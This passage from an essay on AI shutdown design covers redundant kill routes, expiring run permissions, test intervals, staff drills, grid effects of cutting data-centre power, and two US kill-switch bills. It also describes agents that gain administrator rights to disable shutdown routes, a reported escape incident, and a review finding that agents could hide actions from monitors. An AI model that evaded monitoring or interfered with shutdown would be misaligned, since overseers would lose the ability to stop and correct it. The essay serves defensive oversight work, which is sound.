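Reactor designers assume that the strongest control rod is stuck. A similar rule for AI would require the developer to meet the shutdown time limit even if its best shutdown route fails. Suppose the limit for the stop itself is 15 minutes. In tests, stopping the system takes 35 seconds by cancelling credentials, one minute through the scheduler, five minutes through the network and 20 minutes through the power supply. If cancelling credentials fails, the scheduler can still stop the system in time, so the system passes.

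But engineers may use the same login system for the scheduler, the credential service and the network controls. If that system fails, only the power route remains, and it is five minutes too slow. The designer should therefore check the design with each shared service removed in turn, as well as each route. The fix might be as simple as a separate account for the network controls, with its password kept in a safe.

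Counting four shutdown routes can also be misleading, because they don't all stop the same harms. Cutting the network prevents an agent from reaching other companies, but agents on the isolated machines can still damage the data stored there, so the developer has only three routes for stopping that damage.

An agent that gains administrator rights might be able to disable several software shutdown routes at once. In September 2025, TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reported that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, had called for kill switches in the hardware itself. Such a switch would be most useful if the software it stops could not change the switch's settings. It would still need a trigger and someone with the authority to use it at any hour.

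### Permission that runs out

An ordinary stop command works only if it arrives, but if a run needs permission to continue, a lost message stops it. Control Room follows this principle when the central service fails, because engines refuse requests from any job whose permission they can't confirm. According to CIOL, this already applied to all of OpenAI's frontier research workloads when the company announced the system. OpenAI also searches continuously for unauthorised engines that skip the check, because Control Room couldn't stop a job that used one.

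But a misbehaving job keeps its permission while the service is working and nobody has noticed a problem. A stricter design would let permission expire at a fixed time unless someone renewed it. If each permission had lasted an hour and nobody could have renewed it while a serious alert was open, the run on 20 September would have ended within 75 minutes of the escape, even if everyone had thought somebody else was dealing with it.

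Renewing by hand every hour would be too tedious for a training run that lasts weeks. Someone would soon write a script to approve every request, and the system would again rely on a stop command. Software could instead renew each hour as long as no alert is open, while a person renews once a day after reviewing what the run has done. The daily review adds some protection against events that the monitor misses, if the person looks at something other than the monitor's report.

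Refusing every job while the central service is down loses some work. If the service is available 99.9% of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year, and 2,000 agents lose about 17,500 agent-hours, or a thousandth of their annual work. A long outage just before a deadline is more dangerous, because managers will want a switch that lets every job through. Such a switch disables the stop for every job at once, so it should turn itself off within minutes.

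### The interval between tests

A shutdown route can break when someone renames a server or lets an access key expire, and the fault stays hidden until someone next tries to use the route. If such a fault occurs once every five years on average, the formula for hidden faults gives the PFDs below. The last column assumes two routes, either of which can complete the stop, with 10% of their faults in common.

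| Test interval | PFD of one route | PFD of two routes |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Three months | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| One month | 0.008 | 0.0009 |
| One week | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

One shutdown route tested monthly is more reliable than two tested yearly, and testing an existing route is usually cheaper than building another. For a developer with two routes, testing monthly instead of yearly reduces the probability of failure on demand (PFD) by a factor of more than 20.

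Shutdown software usually breaks because someone changes it. A team that releases a new version every week and breaks the shutdown route once in five years breaks it in about one release in 260. The team should test the shutdown route before each release goes live, and keep the scheduled tests to catch outside faults, such as a provider changing its rules.

Engineers can test single-job stops as quickly as they can test the counter behind a compute cap. Stopping 3,000 harmless jobs, each within 35 seconds of the command, would support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.001 for that kind of job. It would provide little evidence about a complete stop, when thousands of jobs check their permission at once and several services cancel keys together. At one complete stop a month, 29 tests without a failure would take almost two and a half years and support only a PFD below 0.1.

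CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room under different conditions, or said how often it has used the system. The 35 seconds are therefore OpenAI's own design figure.

### Drills that include the people

Three thousand successful automated tests would not have found the fault of 20 September, because the run stopped once someone gave the order. To find a fault like that, a drill has to start with the alert and include the staff on duty.

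1. The organisers disable one shutdown route without telling the staff which.
2. A test agent, in an environment with no real data, does something that the monitor should grade as severe.
3. Staff respond as they would to any alert. They know that drills happen but not when, and some take place at night.
4. The organisers measure the time until the last output, using network traffic or power consumption instead of the stop system's own display.
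5. They then look for queued jobs, working access keys and programs that are still running.

Some drills should disable the automatic stop. If staff wait for it anyway, the organisers will have found the confusion that OpenAI described before a real emergency. Other drills should make the on-call engineer's manager unreachable, to test whether the engineer has the authority in practice to stop an expensive run.

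Drill results should change the cap. If the complete response takes two hours instead of one, the hypothetical developer has to cut its agents from 2,000 to 1,000 until a later drill shows an improvement. The slowest drill is the best guide for setting the cap, because averaging it with the others would hide the nights when nobody answered.

Outsiders should run some of the shutdown drills. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Whoever finds a fault in a shutdown drill should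 be able to repeat the test after the fault is reported fixed.

### What a stop can damage

People hesitate to shut down a system if they expect the shutdown to cause harm, so reducing that harm makes the backstop more likely to work.

Training is the easy case. If a run saves its progress every hour, a sudden stop loses half an hour of work on average, plus the time it takes to restart. If a false alarm stopped the run once a month and wasted an hour in total, the loss would be about 0.14% of the month, which is very little compared with the 11 days for which OpenAI stopped its frontier work. I would therefore stop training automatically on any severe alert and accept the false alarms.

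Agents that work in other people's systems need to be stopped with more care. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records may leave them split between two places. Developers can reduce this risk by making agents work in small, reversible steps. The agent can then finish its current step before stopping for a minor alert, but stop immediately for a severe one.

Customers who depend on the model need a fallback during a shutdown. A hospital that uses it to sort referrals, for example, needs an older model or enough clerks to do the work by hand. If the main model handles 10,000 requests a minute and the fallback only 2,000, someone has to decide beforehand which 80% of requests will wait. An older model from the same family may share the fault that caused the shutdown, in which case it has to shut down too.

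Developers need a separate rule for restarting, because the team whose run was stopped will want to resume it. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI assessed paused workloads individually before letting them resume. In September, OpenAI made its restart depend on proof that it had closed the gap and on further red-team attacks, and TechSpot adds that the model involved would not return to training. Such conditions are easier to keep if the developer writes them before the stop. The Salem reactor went back into service with a broken shutdown system because nobody had to show that the system had worked.

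### Sudden loss of load on the grid

Stopping a very large data centre can disturb the electricity supply. On 10 July 2024, a series of faults on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia made the voltage dip repeatedly in less than 90 seconds. Protection systems at nearby data centres switched them to backup power, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once. Power stations were suddenly producing more than customers were using, so frequency and voltage rose. The grid coped, but operators had to bring the voltage back down. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, reviewed the event in January 2025 and issued recommendations on large loads in September 2025.

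The Virginia event, though unrelated to AI safety, illustrates two problems with shutting down AI systems by cutting their power. The data centres kept running on backup power, so cutting the grid supply to a dangerous system might not stop it. The switch has to be between the batteries and the computers. Turning off a large site all at once in an emergency could also cause a similar loss of demand on the grid.

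An operator can stop the dangerous work quickly and reduce power use more slowly. Suppose a site uses 1,000 megawatts at full load and 300 when its chips are idle. Idling the chips within Control Room's 35 seconds would cut demand by 700 megawatts, nearly half the Virginia loss. Instead, the chips could run meaningless calculations after the model stops, so that the site reduces its demand by only 50 megawatts a minute. The model's output would still end within 35 seconds, but demand would take 14 minutes to fall to the idle level.

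If the software routes fail and staff must cut the power, they could turn off 20 halls of 50 megawatts each, one a minute. That would take 20 minutes, which is why the power route was slow in the earlier example. The developer should agree on the sequence with the grid operator beforehand, and decide who may order all the halls off at once if 20 minutes is too long.

### Two bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the government order an AI system to stop. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) as covering the most powerful AI systems and imposing a duty to maintain the capability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is broader and covers safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency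 orders (Section 8).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Must companies build a shutdown capability? | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Trigger | A serious incident that has already happened | An imminent catastrophic risk, with or without an incident |
| Can it stop training? | No | Yes |
| Duration | Not stated | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable orders of up to 90 days |
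| Verification that the company has obeyed | Yes | No |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day per violation, and prison for wilful violations |

The Kill Switch Act would also fine a company up to $2 million a day for lacking the required capability. Its triggers include unintended AI conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor or interfering with a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

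Neither bill would have done much on 20 September. The Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident and doesn't authorize suspending training. The FRONTIER Act could apply to a training run, but only if the danger were far graver. Government orders are too slow when a response is needed within minutes. They are better suited to dealing with a company that refuses to stop or wants to restart too early.

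As introduced, neither bill appears to set a standard for capacity or testing. A company could claim to have a kill switch even if it takes a day to work or has never been tried on more than one run. Under the Kill Switch Act, the government verifies a shutdown after ordering one, so the first complete test might come during an emergency. A better rule would require each company to be able to stop all its covered systems within a stated time, at full load and with its best shutdown route disabled, and to show this in regular drills with an outsider present.

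The bills also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way to suspend a developer's work over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly says otherwise. A short amendment could fix this. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

### Who should be able to stop an AI system

Some opponents of regulation object to the government having such a power at all. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, has long argued that people should be free to try new technologies without asking permission and that the law should deal with harms as they appear. An official who can suspend a company's main product can also threaten to do so for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act makes this worry more serious, because no court could halt a provisional order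 before a final one replaced it.

The Kill Switch Act partly meets the objection because it applies only to the most powerful systems, permits a slowdown as well as a complete stop, and allows orders only after an incident. But it sets no end date for an order, and a company's appeal doesn't suspend the order. Combining the Kill Switch Act's duty to build and verify a shutdown capability with the FRONTIER Act's time limits would meet more of the objection than either bill alone.

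An attacker who captures a kill switch can turn off every service it controls. This is a good reason to require two people to approve the largest shutdowns and to keep the government's order separate from the controls that carry it out. It is a weaker reason to have no switch, because a developer without one cannot shut down its own agents if they are the attackers.

Copies outside the developer's control are harder to shut down. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and the company can't shut those copies down. Its last chance to prevent this is when it decides whether to release the weights. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the requirement covered only copies the developer controlled.

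Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to build an off switch on a much larger scale, so that countries could halt dangerous AI development together. They argue that well before anyone decides to halt, governments would need to know where the advanced chips are, be able to check what they are being used for, and have the legal authority to turn them off. This proposal goes much further than either bill and would be far harder to test, since no group of countries is likely to stop all its AI work for a drill. Governments could still practise on one data centre at a time, after first checking that the official on duty has the right telephone number.
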